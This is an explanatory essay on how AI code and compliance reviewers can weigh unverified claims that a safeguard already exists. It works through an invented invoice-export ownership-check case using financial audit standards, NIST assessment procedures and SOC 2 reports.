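# How AI auditors should weigh unverified claims that a safeguard already exists

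## The problem: an AI reviewer is told that the safeguard is already there

An AI auditor, or AI reviewer, is an AI model that examines code, system designs or compliance records and reports whether they are sound. Much of what it reads is people's claims about safeguards located elsewhere, such as a comment that an earlier function has validated the input, a design document that assigns access control to another component, or a signed report that the company tested its controls. Some of these claims are false, so an auditor will miss real gaps in protection if it believes them all, but it will report gaps that don't exist if it believes none.

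Take an invented but ordinary case. A vendor sells an invoicing service to many business customers, and one of its developers submits a change that lets a customer export an invoice. An AI reviewer reads the change before it goes in. The new function does roughly this:

```
export_invoice(invoice_number):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_number)
    return make_pdf(invoice)
```

Those lines don't check whether the customer asking for the invoice owns it. The reviewer also has two documents. One is the architecture note, in which the vendor's engineers wrote that the gateway, which every outside request passes through, keeps customers' data apart on all routes. The other is the vendor's clean security attestation from an outside examiner.

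In fact the gateway checks only that the caller is logged in. Any logged-in customer can put another customer's invoice number into the request and receive that invoice. The reviewer does not know this. It has a function with no check in it and two documents that could lead it to conclude that the check is done elsewhere.

### The terms, applied to the invoice export

A safeguard (auditors say "control") is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm. Here it is an ownership check, in which some part of the system compares the invoice's owner with the caller before handing over the invoice. Instead of the export function, the gateway could do this, or the database could refuse to return another customer's records. Many well-built systems put the check in one shared place so that no developer can forget it. The export function's code therefore shows that the function has no check of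 its own, but not whether the check exists elsewhere.

A claim is any statement that a safeguard exists or works, whoever makes it and wherever it appears. The engineers' sentence about the gateway is a claim, and so is a code comment reading "caller already authorised". An attestation is a more formal claim, signed by the safeguards' owner or an outside examiner. An attestation is "clean" if the signer reported no serious failures among the safeguards examined. The export function is new, so the examiner did not look at it.

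Evidence is anything that bears on the truth of the claim other than the fact that somebody made it. The gateway's configuration would count, and so would the response when a tester logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. Financial auditors have long made this distinction. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, summarises their standards: asking management is not sufficient evidence by itself, the answers need corroboration, and the opinion of the party under audit is not evidence. In one of Wang's test cases, a fictional manufacturer has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, where the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management explains the gap by pointing to two customers with signed payment plans, worth $550,000 each, but has documents for only the first. The evidence supports a figure of $1.4 million, because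 management gets credit only for the plan it documented.

Auditors also separate a safeguard's design from its operation. Design is whether the safeguard would work if carried out as described, and operation is whether people or machines carried it out every time over the period being audited. The vendor's safeguard fails on operation, since the gateway never compares owners. But a careful reader might have doubted the design first. A request to export an invoice carries a login and an invoice number. The gateway can't compare the login with the invoice's owner unless it can look up who that is, and the engineers described no such lookup.

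Their sentence is a false assurance, a claim that a safeguard is present when it is not. A false alarm is a claim or finding that a safeguard is missing when it is present. If the database had been filtering records by customer all along, a report of "no ownership check" would have been a false alarm. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI auditors fabricated notes of both kinds, and the false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claim more than the false alarms did. An auditor shows deference when it shifts its verdict towards a claim it has not checked.

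### Three policies

The reviewer could defer to the document, which says the gateway handles separation, and pass the export function. There are good reasons to do so. The engineers who wrote the note know the system much better than the reviewer does. Missing context is also a common complaint about AI in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company, who attributed AI's imprecision to its ignorance of the codebase and of what the team knows. One of them works in repositories of 22,000 to 25,000 projects, where an AI may never find out how a particular project does things. Documents are the easiest way to supply that context. A reviewer that disregarded them would flag every function behind the gateway, including those where a shared check works.

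If the reviewer trusts the note and the note is wrong, customers can read each other's invoices, and the review has made the flaw harder to find. The vendor now has an approval that looks like a second opinion, although it rests on the note alone. Later reviewers may not look closely either. In a survey that Newman and colleagues ran alongside the interviews, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they had wanted to. One interviewee said that many colleagues "just rubber stamp" changes.

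A stricter reviewer would treat each safeguard as missing until someone shows it working. This policy has become more attractive now that AI can do the testing cheaply. Human auditors test samples because they cannot test everything, but with AI "we can test the complete [data] population", according to Cath Burnet, head of audit at the accounting firm KPMG in the UK, who was discussing the firm's trial of AI agents (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). Accepting only tests also gives nobody a reason to write reassuring sentences, which are easier to write than a passing test is to fake. The policy finds the hole in the invoice export.

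It also reports a hole wherever the safeguard exists but the reviewer can't see it. Suppose fifty functions sit behind a gateway that does check ownership. The developers get fifty false findings and learn to close them unread, so they also close the next one, which is about a real hole. Liu and Gao point out that developers already cite false positives as a main reason for not using static analysers, the programs that look for defects in code without running it. The code-hosting company GitHub holds back its own AI reviewer, Copilot, because of this danger. Its March 2026 post, *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, gives the rule "Silence is better than noise" and reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. Developers are already less likely to adopt suggestions from AI agents than from human reviewers, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026),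 which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects.

The reviewer can also keep asking for more proof indefinitely. If the vendor produces a configuration file with the ownership check in it, the reviewer can ask whether that file is the one now running, and then who confirmed that. Checking more items may also mean checking each one less conclusively. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, says in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that when AI procedures cover a whole population of records instead of a sample, the results for each item may be less conclusive than those of traditional audit work.

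The remaining policy is to take the note as some reason to think that the gateway does the check, ask what happens if it does not, and test when the possible harm justifies the effort of testing. Here the reviewer tests, because a failure would open every customer's invoices to every other customer, and the test needs only two test accounts and one request. If the engineers had instead written that the gateway limits each customer to a hundred exports an hour, the reviewer might reasonably have taken their word for it. The FRC reasons similarly about AI tools themselves, saying that how much confidence an auditor should have in a tool's output depends on how the auditor will use and rely on it.

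This third policy fails when the reviewer underestimates the harm or trusts the note too much, because it then skips the test and accepts the claim, just as a deferential reviewer would. The policy is also harder to supervise. Anyone can check whether a reviewer followed the rule "always believe" or "never believe", but people can disagree afterwards about whether "test where it matters" required a test. It is still the best of the three, because the other two ignore how much harm a mistake could do. If the reviewer cannot run the test, it can still report truthfully that the vendor claims the safeguard exists and that the review did not confirm it.

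### What changes when the reviewer is an AI

Human reviewers face the same choice and make the same mistakes, but an AI reviewer's position differs in a few ways, most of which make a false assurance more dangerous.

A language model receives the code, the architecture note and the attestation as one stream of text. Unless the review's builder adds labels, little separates the thing under review from somebody's claims about it. A human reviewer would open the note in another window, and might remember that its author left two years ago. The FRC lists misleading supporting information as a cause of deficient AI output, and gives the example of an auditor who uploads a memo from the previous year as context. Parts of the memo are out of date, which distorts what the AI prioritises, and the final output lacks important considerations. Newer review tools take in more of this surrounding text.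 GitHub says Copilot reads linked issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and keeps a memory across reviews. The extra reading helps it notice code that looks reasonable by itself but does not meet the project's requirements. It also makes the tool more likely to encounter a false assurance, and its memory could carry one from an old review into a new one.

The AI reviewer often cannot see the system the claim describes. The export function is in one repository, while the gateway's settings may be in another or only in the running service. Even a model that could easily write the test request would still need the two accounts and permission to send it. An engineer in the same position would message whoever runs the gateway.

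Audit firms are facing a version of this problem. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reported on 19 November that KPMG had run more than 100 AI agents through all phases of one company's audit, alongside the conventional audit. KPMG's staff set the agents' objectives and gave them information about the company and its previous audits. An auditor had to step in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. The firm plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, although Burnet said that the technology could not yet handle thousands (Kobie, 2026, *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*). Such agents depend heavily on what people choose to give them, and people can easily give them a confident description of a control.

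A human reviewer who trusts a bad architecture note can make that mistake only on the changes they review, and a colleague may be more suspicious. An AI reviewer that runs with the same model, instructions and note each time will tend to repeat the mistake on every change that touches the gateway, possibly across thousands of reviews before anybody notices. By GitHub's figures, Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, and more than 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. The survey of 2,590 developers by Newman and colleagues, conducted in July and August 2026, suggests that AI review is similarly widespread inside a single company. In that survey, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

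Repetition matters most when many verdicts depend on one safeguard. The FRC describes an AI tool that checks a series of controls one by one against set criteria, then combines the results. Because nobody prompted the tool to look for weak points the controls share, its overall verdict may overstate how well they work. The vendor's gateway is such a shared weak point. If fifty functions each pass because "the gateway handles it", all fifty approvals depend on one unchecked claim.

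An AI may have written that sentence. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), an AI reviewed at least 248,641 of 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents (8.8%), and in about 208,000 of those cases the reviewer and the author came from the same product. One copy of a model can therefore write the comment "access already checked upstream" just because such comments are common, and another copy can then read it as a fact about the system.

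## Turning the claim into statements that can be tested

The vendor's engineers wrote that the gateway keeps customers' data apart on all routes. A reviewer can't test that sentence directly, because it is true in one sense and false in another. The gateway does turn away people who have not logged in, and an engineer might honestly call that keeping data apart. So the reviewer has to work out which conditions must hold to prevent one customer from exporting another's invoice, then write each one down separately with an observation that would show it to be false.

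For the invoice export there are six conditions:

1. The mechanism exists, meaning that some step in the gateway compares the invoice's owner with the caller. This is false if a full search of the gateway's code and settings turns up nothing that looks up an invoice's owner.
2. The mechanism is on in the version now running. This is false if the live settings have it off, or if the live release is older than the check.
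3. It covers this route. This is false if the export route is on a list of exemptions, or if a request can reach the export function without passing through the gateway, for instance from an internal job.
4. It checks ownership and not only login. This is false if a tester logs in as one customer, asks for another's invoice and gets it.
5. It refuses when it fails. Suppose the gateway looks up owners in a database and the database stops answering. The statement is false if a tester cuts that connection in a test copy and the gateway lets the request through.
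6. It worked throughout the period under review. This is false if the logs contain a single export to the wrong customer, or if the change history has the check off for a week in March.

One request can test several of these statements. If the tester gets the other customer's invoice, the claim is false for this route, though the tester doesn't yet know whether the check is missing, off or bypassed. If the system refuses, the tester should also confirm that each customer can still export its own invoices, in case the route is broken. If they can, the refusal means that some ownership check is on and covers the route, at least for those two accounts at that moment. It doesn't show whether the check works during a database failure or whether it was working last March.

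A badly chosen test can pass even if the safeguard is missing. The easiest test to write, for example, sends a request with no login. The vendor's gateway refuses that request, but so would a gateway that compares owners, so the refusal doesn't help the reviewer tell whether the vendor's gateway compares them.

Financial auditors break up claims in a similar way. *AS 2201*, a standard from the US company audit regulator, PCAOB, lists five assertions behind the items in a company's accounts. For money that customers owe, the debts must exist, the list must be complete, the amounts must be realistic, the company must have the right to the money, and the accounts must present it properly. A signed order is good evidence that a debt exists but poor evidence that the customer will pay. The standard suggests that auditors ask "what could go wrong?" to find the likely sources of error.

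That question also helps auditors decide roughly when to stop splitting the claim. It is worth splitting further if one part could fail while the others hold, and that failure would let an invoice reach the wrong customer.

### How assessors of US federal systems do it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of safeguards for federal computer systems, SP 800-53, and a companion on how to assess them, SP 800-53A. An earlier edition of the companion, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2014), introduced a format that splits safeguards into finer "determination statements" wherever possible. Each statement completes the words "determine if", and the assessor makes a finding on each. NIST wanted a format that let assessors target particular weaknesses and that automated tools could use. A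 newer edition (NIST, 2022) has since replaced the 2014 one.

NIST, for example, split the safeguard "disable inactive accounts" into two statements: that the organisation defines how long an account may sit unused, and that the system disables accounts after that time. A company can satisfy the first with one line in a policy, even if accounts unused for ten years still work.

Assessors can examine things such as documents and settings, interview people, or test a mechanism by running it under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the procedures for outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Its item on access enforcement has two determination statements: that the system enforces approved authorisations for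 access to the sensitive information in accordance with the access policies, and that it does the same for access to system resources.

Put the customers' invoices in place of the government information, and the item runs as follows.

The reviewer examines the access policy first because it should contain the rule, for example that a customer's staff may read only that customer's invoices. Ross and Pillitteri also list design documents, system settings, records of who has which permissions, and audit records. The reviewer would find a login check in the gateway's settings, but nothing that looks up an invoice's owner.

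The reviewer next interviews the people who run the gateway and the developers who built it, and can ask them where the gateway looks up who owns a given invoice. "It's all handled in the gateway" only repeats the note, while a good answer leads to code or a database table that the reviewer can examine.

For the test, the reviewer logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. It expects a refusal but receives the invoice, so it records the finding "other than satisfied" rather than "satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri also allow this finding when the assessor could not get enough information. A reviewer with no access to the running gateway might therefore record the same finding without having found a fault, and would need to explain which reason applied.

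The item is weak here because an assessor compares the system with the vendor's own policy. If that policy requires only that customers log in, the gateway can enforce it perfectly while customers read each other's invoices. NIST's commentary on the safeguard, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-3*, helps somewhat because it describes access policies as controlling access between users and objects such as files and records, and a login check doesn't test which object a user requests. But the reviewer may still have to state the rule that customers may read only their own invoices before testing anything.

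NIST also leaves much to the assessor's choice. The access item has no separate statements for the running version, the route or behaviour during a failure, so the reviewer has to add them. Ross and Pillitteri set no expected number of methods, which means an assessor can reach "satisfied" without a test. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the draft of the current edition, came with a warning that assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". Still, an AI reviewer that has only files can only examine, and anyone who reads its verdict needs to know that.

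The federal method is more helpful for the problem of fifty functions behind one gateway. *800-53a*, a set of notes on the NIST companion, says that assessors examine a shared safeguard once, then verify only that each system relying on it actually inherits and uses it. The vendor could have someone test the gateway's ownership check properly once, and the reviewer of each new function would then only need to confirm that its route goes through that check. Someone would have to test the check again when the gateway changes.

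### What people assert in each kind of document

A code comment such as "caller already authorised" records what its author believed about the code path they had in mind. The author rarely writes which check authorised the caller or what the caller is allowed to do. Another developer may later call the same function from a new place where the caller has not been authorised, and the comment will remain even though it is false for that call.

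An architecture note describes how the parts of a system divide the work. Engineers often use the present tense both for a system that exists and for one that somebody only meant to build. The vendor's note also predates the export function, so "all routes" referred to fewer routes than there are now. The note is still useful because the reviewer can start looking for the ownership check at the gateway.

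A policy is an instruction, such as "Customers may access only their own data". The vendor's managers want people and machines to follow it, and it remains their policy even if everyone breaks it. The NIST catalogue separates writing a rule from enforcing it. In FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, where the US programme for authorising government cloud services reproduces the current text, developing an access policy is one safeguard (AC-01) and enforcing authorisations is another (AC-03). A related entry on separating information flows has a blank where each organisation must specify the separations it requires. The vendor's engineers wrote that data stays apart without specifying what counts as apart.

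An earlier approval means that somebody accepted a particular change in a particular version on a particular day. Unless the approver wrote down what they checked, a later reviewer can't tell whether that person tested the gateway or read the same note.

A clean report from a scanning tool means that the tool applied its rules to certain files and found no match. General-purpose scanners look for known patterns of bad code, and a missing ownership check often has no such pattern, because the rule about who owns an invoice is specific to the vendor. In that case, "no issues found" doesn't show whether the code checks ownership. The scan may also have left out the gateway's settings.

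ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means that a certification body audited a company's management system, within a stated scope, and concluded that it met the standard. The management system is the set of procedures the company uses to identify its risks, choose safeguards and review them. The company lists the chosen safeguards in a separate document, the statement of applicability. So the certificate is some reason to think that the vendor has an orderly way of deciding where invoice ownership should be checked, but it is not an assertion that the gateway checks it.

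### Inside a SOC 2 report

The vendor's attestation is a SOC 2 report, which is common among companies that run software for other businesses. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the framework, and an accounting firm carries out the examination. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but a report need not cover all five. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, the criteria date from 2017 and their supporting guidance was revised in 2022. The criteria are general, and the vendor chooses the safeguards it intends to use to meet them, so the reviewer should not assume that the accounting firm examined an ownership check.

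A SOC 2 report contains statements from two parties, which a reviewer should keep apart. According to *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting*, by the audit firm A-LIGN, the vendor's management asserts that the description of the system is accurate and that the safeguards meet the criteria. That assertion comes from the same company as the engineers' note, so only the examiner's opinion is independent. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Company, describes a vendor whose "SOC 2" contained a management assertion, a system description and a list of controls, but no opinion from any accounting firm.

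The examiner gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the safeguards are suitably designed. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the opinion in some engagements also covers whether the safeguards operated effectively, and the examiner then describes the tests and their results. A Type 1 report covers design at a single date, while for a Type 2 report the examiner also tests operation over a period, often six or twelve months.

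Suppose the vendor has a Type 2 report for the twelve months to 30 June, and the developer submitted the export function in November. The report can't cover the new route, but it could still be good evidence about the gateway if the examiner tested the relevant control there and the vendor hasn't changed it since.

The reviewer also has to find the boundary of the system, because the opinion covers only the services, software, people and data that management describes. A comparison of report types on the US Department of Labor's website (2022) includes management's assertion that the description fairly presents the system "designed and implemented throughout the specified period". If the vendor also sells a payroll product but left it out of the description, the examiner's opinion does not apply to payroll, even if the vendor's home page displays a badge.

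Part of the system may belong to another company. If a cloud provider runs the gateway, the vendor can leave the provider's safeguards out of the examination (auditors call this "carving out" a subservice organisation). The examiner then doesn't test them, and the vendor lists what it assumes the provider does. In the invoice example, that could exclude the one component the whole claim depends on. The reviewer would then need the provider's own report or a test of that component.

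Vendors leave other safeguards, formally called complementary user entity controls, to the customer. For example, a vendor may assume that each customer deletes the accounts of staff who leave, and the vendor's own safeguards may not achieve their purpose if the customer doesn't. Neither arrangement indicates a problem, and the AICPA's *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination* is a model for a report that has both. But a reviewer who wants to rely on the safeguards has to check that somebody is doing the parts the vendor assigned to others.

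Exceptions are cases in which an examiner tested a safeguard and found that it had not worked. An examiner might write, for example, that 2 of 25 former employees kept their access for more than a day. The opinion can still be clean if the examiner judges that the vendor met the criteria despite the lapse. A failure that matters a great deal to one particular claim may therefore not appear on the first page, so the reviewer has to read the test results.

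Those pages are the most useful part for the invoice export, because they set out what the vendor said each safeguard does and how the examiner tested it. Suppose the only line about the vendor's gateway reads "users must log in before the gateway accepts a request", with no exceptions noted. The examiner did the work properly and the line is true, but it covers only login, and the reviewer needs to know about ownership.

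The table compares the six statements with the engineers' note and this SOC 2 report. "Touched" means only that somebody made a claim or ran a test relevant to the statement.

| Statement about the ownership check | Engineers' note | SOC 2 report, year to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism exists | Touched: the engineers claim separation but describe no lookup of owners | Untouched: the examiner tested a login check |
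| It is on in the running version | Untouched: the engineers describe a design, not a release | Untouched: the test concerned login, in an earlier period |
| It covers the export route | Touched: "all routes", written before this one existed | Untouched: the route is newer than the report |
| It checks ownership and not only login | Touched loosely: "keeps data apart" could mean either | Untouched: the examiner tested login only |
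| It refuses when it fails | Untouched | Untouched |
| It worked throughout the period | Untouched | Untouched: the year of evidence is about login |

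## Which evidence counts, by the rules of auditing

Neither the engineers' note nor the SOC 2 report settles any of the six statements about the gateway, so the reviewer needs other evidence. Financial auditors follow written rules about which kinds of evidence are most reliable, because nearly everything they learn about a company comes from the company itself. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules, including *AS 1105* on evidence in general and *AS 2201* on testing the controls behind a company's accounts. Many other countries adopt or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which include *ISA 500* on evidence and *ISA 580* on signed statements from management.

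The IAASB published a draft revision of ISA 500 on 5 August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December (IAASB, 2026). IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027. Until then the existing standard applies. The draft has a new definition of audit evidence and stricter requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable, but the board decided against writing rules for particular technologies. None of the changes it has announced would give a company's own claims more weight.

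### Enough evidence, of the right kind

The PCAOB requires evidence that is both "sufficient" and "appropriate". Sufficiency refers to quantity. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher and less when each piece is better, but the PCAOB adds that more of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Suppose the sentence about the gateway appears in the architecture note, a setup guide, a training page and six code comments. If the engineers copied it from one place to the next, the reviewer should count all nine appearances as one statement. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the UK's version of the international standard, agreement is worth more when the sources are different.

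Appropriate evidence is relevant and reliable. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the statement being tested. In the FRC's example, an auditor who suspects that some of the bills a company has recorded as owed are false can check those records. If the auditor suspects instead that the company left some bills out, the recorded ones won't help, and the auditor should look at unpaid invoices and later payments.

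The same thing happens with routes. A gateway's settings may list the protected routes, and a reviewer could check every entry without finding a route that somebody forgot to add. To find it, the reviewer has to start from the application's own list of routes and look up each one in the gateway's settings.

Reliability is how far the evidence can be trusted. The PCAOB generally prefers a knowledgeable source outside the company to the company's internal sources, evidence the auditor obtained directly to evidence obtained through someone else, and original documents to copies. It also considers a company's information more reliable if the company has effective controls over that information. A gateway log that any engineer can edit is therefore weaker evidence than one that nobody can change after the fact.

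The FRC warns that these generalisations have important exceptions. An independent source may not know the facts. One of the vendor's customers might say in good faith that its invoices have never leaked, but it can't see who exported them.

When auditors use information the company produced, they also have to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and check that it is detailed enough for the purpose. Detail matters a good deal in logs. If the gateway records only "export allowed", with no invoice number, the log can be accurate and still not show whose invoice was exported.

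### From asking to doing

In AS 2201, the PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance. Suppose a manager must compare each large payment with its purchase order before approving it. An auditor can ask the manager whether she does this (inquiry), watch her do it (observation), look through her approval records (inspection), or repeat the comparison for some payments (reperformance).

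Under the same standard, inquiry alone never supports a conclusion that a control is effective. The PCAOB doesn't argue the point at length, but two reasons are fairly obvious. People have an interest in how an audit of their own work turns out. They may also be sincerely wrong, which is probably the more common problem in software. If the vendor's engineers misunderstand what their gateway does, a reviewer who asks them will get the same misunderstanding, perhaps in more detail. In the invoice case, the engineers are honest, but the gateway doesn't compare owners. CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, an alert from a US association of audit firms, tells auditors that believing management is honest is no reason to accept less than persuasive evidence.

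Asking is much more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. The FRC notes that inquiry may produce evidence that something is wrong, but is ordinarily not enough to show that nothing is. If the gateway's owner replies "no, we only check the login", the reviewer can put that in a finding, because the owner is in a position to know and has little reason to invent a defect. Similarly, the PCAOB says that for tests of all kinds, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

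Asking may be enough in one situation, when an auditor is updating an earlier test. Auditors often test a control some months before the date they report on, then have to cover the remaining months. If the risk that the control has stopped working is low, the PCAOB accepts that inquiry alone might be enough for those months. A reviewer who has a good test of the gateway from October could perhaps ask in November whether anyone has changed it since, although the change history would be better evidence. Some auditors don't even ask. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives the example of a team that tested controls partway through the year and then did nothing more, "including inquiries", until year-end.

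Observation ranks second from the bottom because it covers only the moment when the auditor is watching, and because people may work differently when watched. A gateway works the same whether or not anyone is watching, but the engineer demonstrating it chooses which account and route to show.

The ranking applies only to tests of the same thing. The request with no login is reperformance, the strongest kind of test, but it tests the wrong thing. The reviewer would learn more from one good answer about where the gateway looks up an invoice's owner than from a hundred such requests. So the reviewer has to check relevance first and use the ranking only to choose among the relevant tests.

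The riskier a control is, the further up the order an auditor needs to go. The PCAOB defines the risk of a control as the chance that it doesn't work, together with the chance that its failure would have serious consequences. Recent changes, a history of errors and heavy dependence on other controls all raise it. Under *ISA 330*, the international standard on responding to risk, the more an auditor relies on a control, the more persuasive the evidence must be. By that rule, a gateway that fifty functions depend on needs more persuasive evidence than a check inside one of them.

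### Signatures and signed statements

Many controls are reviews, in which, for example, a manager reads a monthly report, looks for anything odd and signs it. A manager could also sign the report without reading it. CAQ, summarising advice from PCAOB staff, writes that checking for the signature "provides little or no evidence by itself" about whether the control is effective.

Auditors should examine the work behind the manager's sign-off: what she would have treated as unusual, which differences she investigated, what she concluded, and whether the report she used was accurate. For a code review, the equivalent is the discussion attached to the approval. A comment such as "Logged in as customer B, asked for A's invoice, got refused" records a test that another reviewer could repeat.

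Auditors have long known to check that a control works before relying on it, but some still don't. The PCAOB's list of common deficiencies for 2024 includes teams that did not evaluate what a control's owner did to review the assumptions behind a valuation. It also describes a team that relied on reports because they came from the company's system, without testing the controls meant to keep those reports accurate and complete. An AI reviewer that accepts "access control: pass" on a compliance dashboard without checking further makes much the same mistake.

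Management's written representations are a more formal kind of signed statement: letters in which a company's managers confirm certain matters to the auditor, such as that they have handed over all relevant information. Under the Australian standard, AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018), which conforms with ISA 580, the auditor must obtain these letters as evidence, but they are never sufficient by themselves on any matter they cover. A reliable letter also does not reduce the other evidence the auditor needs.

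Auditors require a signed letter from managers, even though it replaces no other work, because they can't find out whether managers have disclosed everything without asking them. The AUASB also expects that having to write a statement down will make some managers think harder about it. A refusal to sign is a warning, and so is a letter that conflicts with other evidence. The auditor then has to try to resolve the conflict and, if that fails, reconsider how far to trust management on everything else. Likewise, if a reviewer disproves a claim in an architecture note by downloading another customer's invoice, it should recheck whatever else it accepted from that note.

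ISA 580 became this strict partly because regulators and standard-setters feared that auditors relied too heavily on the letters. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008), a staff paper on the revised standard, says the older rule required auditors to obtain a letter on important matters when they could not reasonably expect other sufficient evidence to exist. A few commenters on the new draft wanted that rule back. The board refused because the rule might encourage over-reliance. It thought such situations would be extremely rare, and that an auditor in one should consider what the missing evidence meant for the audit opinion.

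An AI reviewer is often in this situation. It has the engineers' claim but cannot see the gateway, and it may give the claim more weight because it has no other evidence. By the board's reasoning, the lack of other evidence does not strengthen the claim, and the reviewer has to report it as a gap.

### Files that the audited company passes on

Even good outside evidence often reaches the auditor through the company, which could have altered it. The PCAOB added a rule to AS 1105 on electronic information that a company received from someone else, such as bank records or purchase orders. The rule applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls over its handling.

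Audit firms asked how much testing this required. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) says the regulator will not object if an auditor does no separate tests after concluding that there is no more than a "remote possibility" of a change that would make the information unreliable. PCAOB staff then published three worked cases in *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025).

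In the first case, suppliers email a company many small invoices as PDF files, and the company stores them exactly as they arrive. The risk is low and no single invoice matters much, so the auditor needs no separate test. In the second, a bank sends a daily feed of customers' payments, which the company converts into another format for its accounting system. The auditor does have to test this data, for instance by comparing a selection of payments with the bank's own statements. In the third, a manager typed tax rates into a system. The auditor already planned to compare them with the tax authorities' websites, and that comparison is enough.

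AI reviewers get most of their evidence this way. Suppose a cloud provider runs the vendor's gateway. A script exports the live settings, and a developer shortens the file to fit the reviewer's input. The developer might cut the list of exempted routes without realising that it matters. This is most like the bank feed, because somebody processed the information between its source and the auditor. The reviewer can apply a similar remedy by fetching a few of the settings directly from the provider and comparing them with the file. If it can't, it should at least record that it read a shortened copy.

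### The same tests in the hands of an AI reviewer

The table lists what an AI reviewer might do about the invoice export, following the auditors' order of tests. Reading the note comes first, although it hardly counts as a test under the auditors' rules because the engineers made their statement before anyone asked them a question.

| What the reviewer does | Auditors' term | What it can find out | Main weakness |
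|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the engineers' note | Management's statement | Where the check is supposed to be | The engineers may be wrong |
| Asks the gateway's owner | Inquiry | Where the owner lookup happens, or that there is none | The owner may share the engineers' mistake |
| Watches an engineer demonstrate a refusal | Observation | How the gateway treats that request at that moment | The engineer chooses the request |
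| Reads the gateway's configuration | Inspection | Whether a comparison exists and which routes it covers | The file may differ from the live settings |
| Reads the gateway's logs | Inspection | What the gateway did over a period | The logs may omit the invoice's owner |
| Requests an invoice as the wrong customer | Reperformance | Whether this route refuses now | It covers one route and two accounts |

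The PCAOB does not rank configuration against logs, since both are documents to inspect. The configuration is mainly useful for assessing a safeguard's design, and the logs for assessing its operation.

Detailed logs also allow a second kind of reperformance, closer to the accounting sense of the word. For each past export, the reviewer finds out who owned the invoice and who requested the export, then compares the two, as the gateway should have done. Software can do this for every export on record. The PCAOB says auditors might test everything instead of a sample when, for example, they can automate a procedure effectively.

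Finding no mismatches could mean that the gateway compares owners, or only that no customer has ever tried another customer's invoice number. CAQ reminds auditors that finding no errors in the accounts isn't enough to infer that a control is effective. For the same reason, a year without a leak is weak evidence that the gateway compares owners.

Auditors also combine these methods in a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its start to the final record. According to the PCAOB, a walkthrough that includes asking, watching and reading is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. A reviewer with access to both repositories could follow one export request from the login, through the gateway and the export function, to the finished PDF, and would find that no step compares the user making the request with the invoice's owner.

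### Where the comparison with financial audit breaks down

Much of the auditors' method assumes that people repeat a task with varying care. A clerk who checks 400 payments may do it properly 390 times, and a sample helps auditors estimate how often she makes mistakes. A gateway runs the same code on every request, so testing it with twenty-five identical requests shows little more than testing it with one. The PCAOB partly recognises this difference, as it generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided the company's general controls over its technology are effective.

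In the vendor's case, the route, the software version, the settings and whether the owner database is up can all vary. A reviewer who can make only ten requests should spread them over those differences. If the safeguard is itself a language model, such as a filter for harmful requests, it may treat the same input differently each time, so repeating a request is useful. The PCAOB does not let auditors project results from items they picked for a particular characteristic onto the whole population, and the same rule applies here. If the reviewer tests the export route because it looks risky, the result is evidence about the other forty-nine routes only if they all go through the same check.

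Access is a bigger difference. The IAASB paper sets out that, under the international standards, an audit proceeds on the basis that management will supply what the auditor asks for and give "unrestricted access" to the staff the auditor needs to question. An auditor who doesn't get that access can't simply issue the usual opinion. An AI reviewer has only the access its builder set up, so it would make little sense to require it to obtain sufficient evidence. But it can still follow the rule that inquiry alone is not enough, because that rule limits what the reviewer may conclude and requires no access.

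Financial auditors are also accountable for their opinions. The PCAOB reported that in 2024 its inspectors found at least one deficiency in 76% of the finished audits they had picked at random. They expected to class about 19% of the randomly picked audits among the most serious cases, in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. These auditors were trained professionals with legal duties and a regulator checking their work, so it would be optimistic to expect an AI reviewer to follow the same rules reliably just because its instructions contain them.

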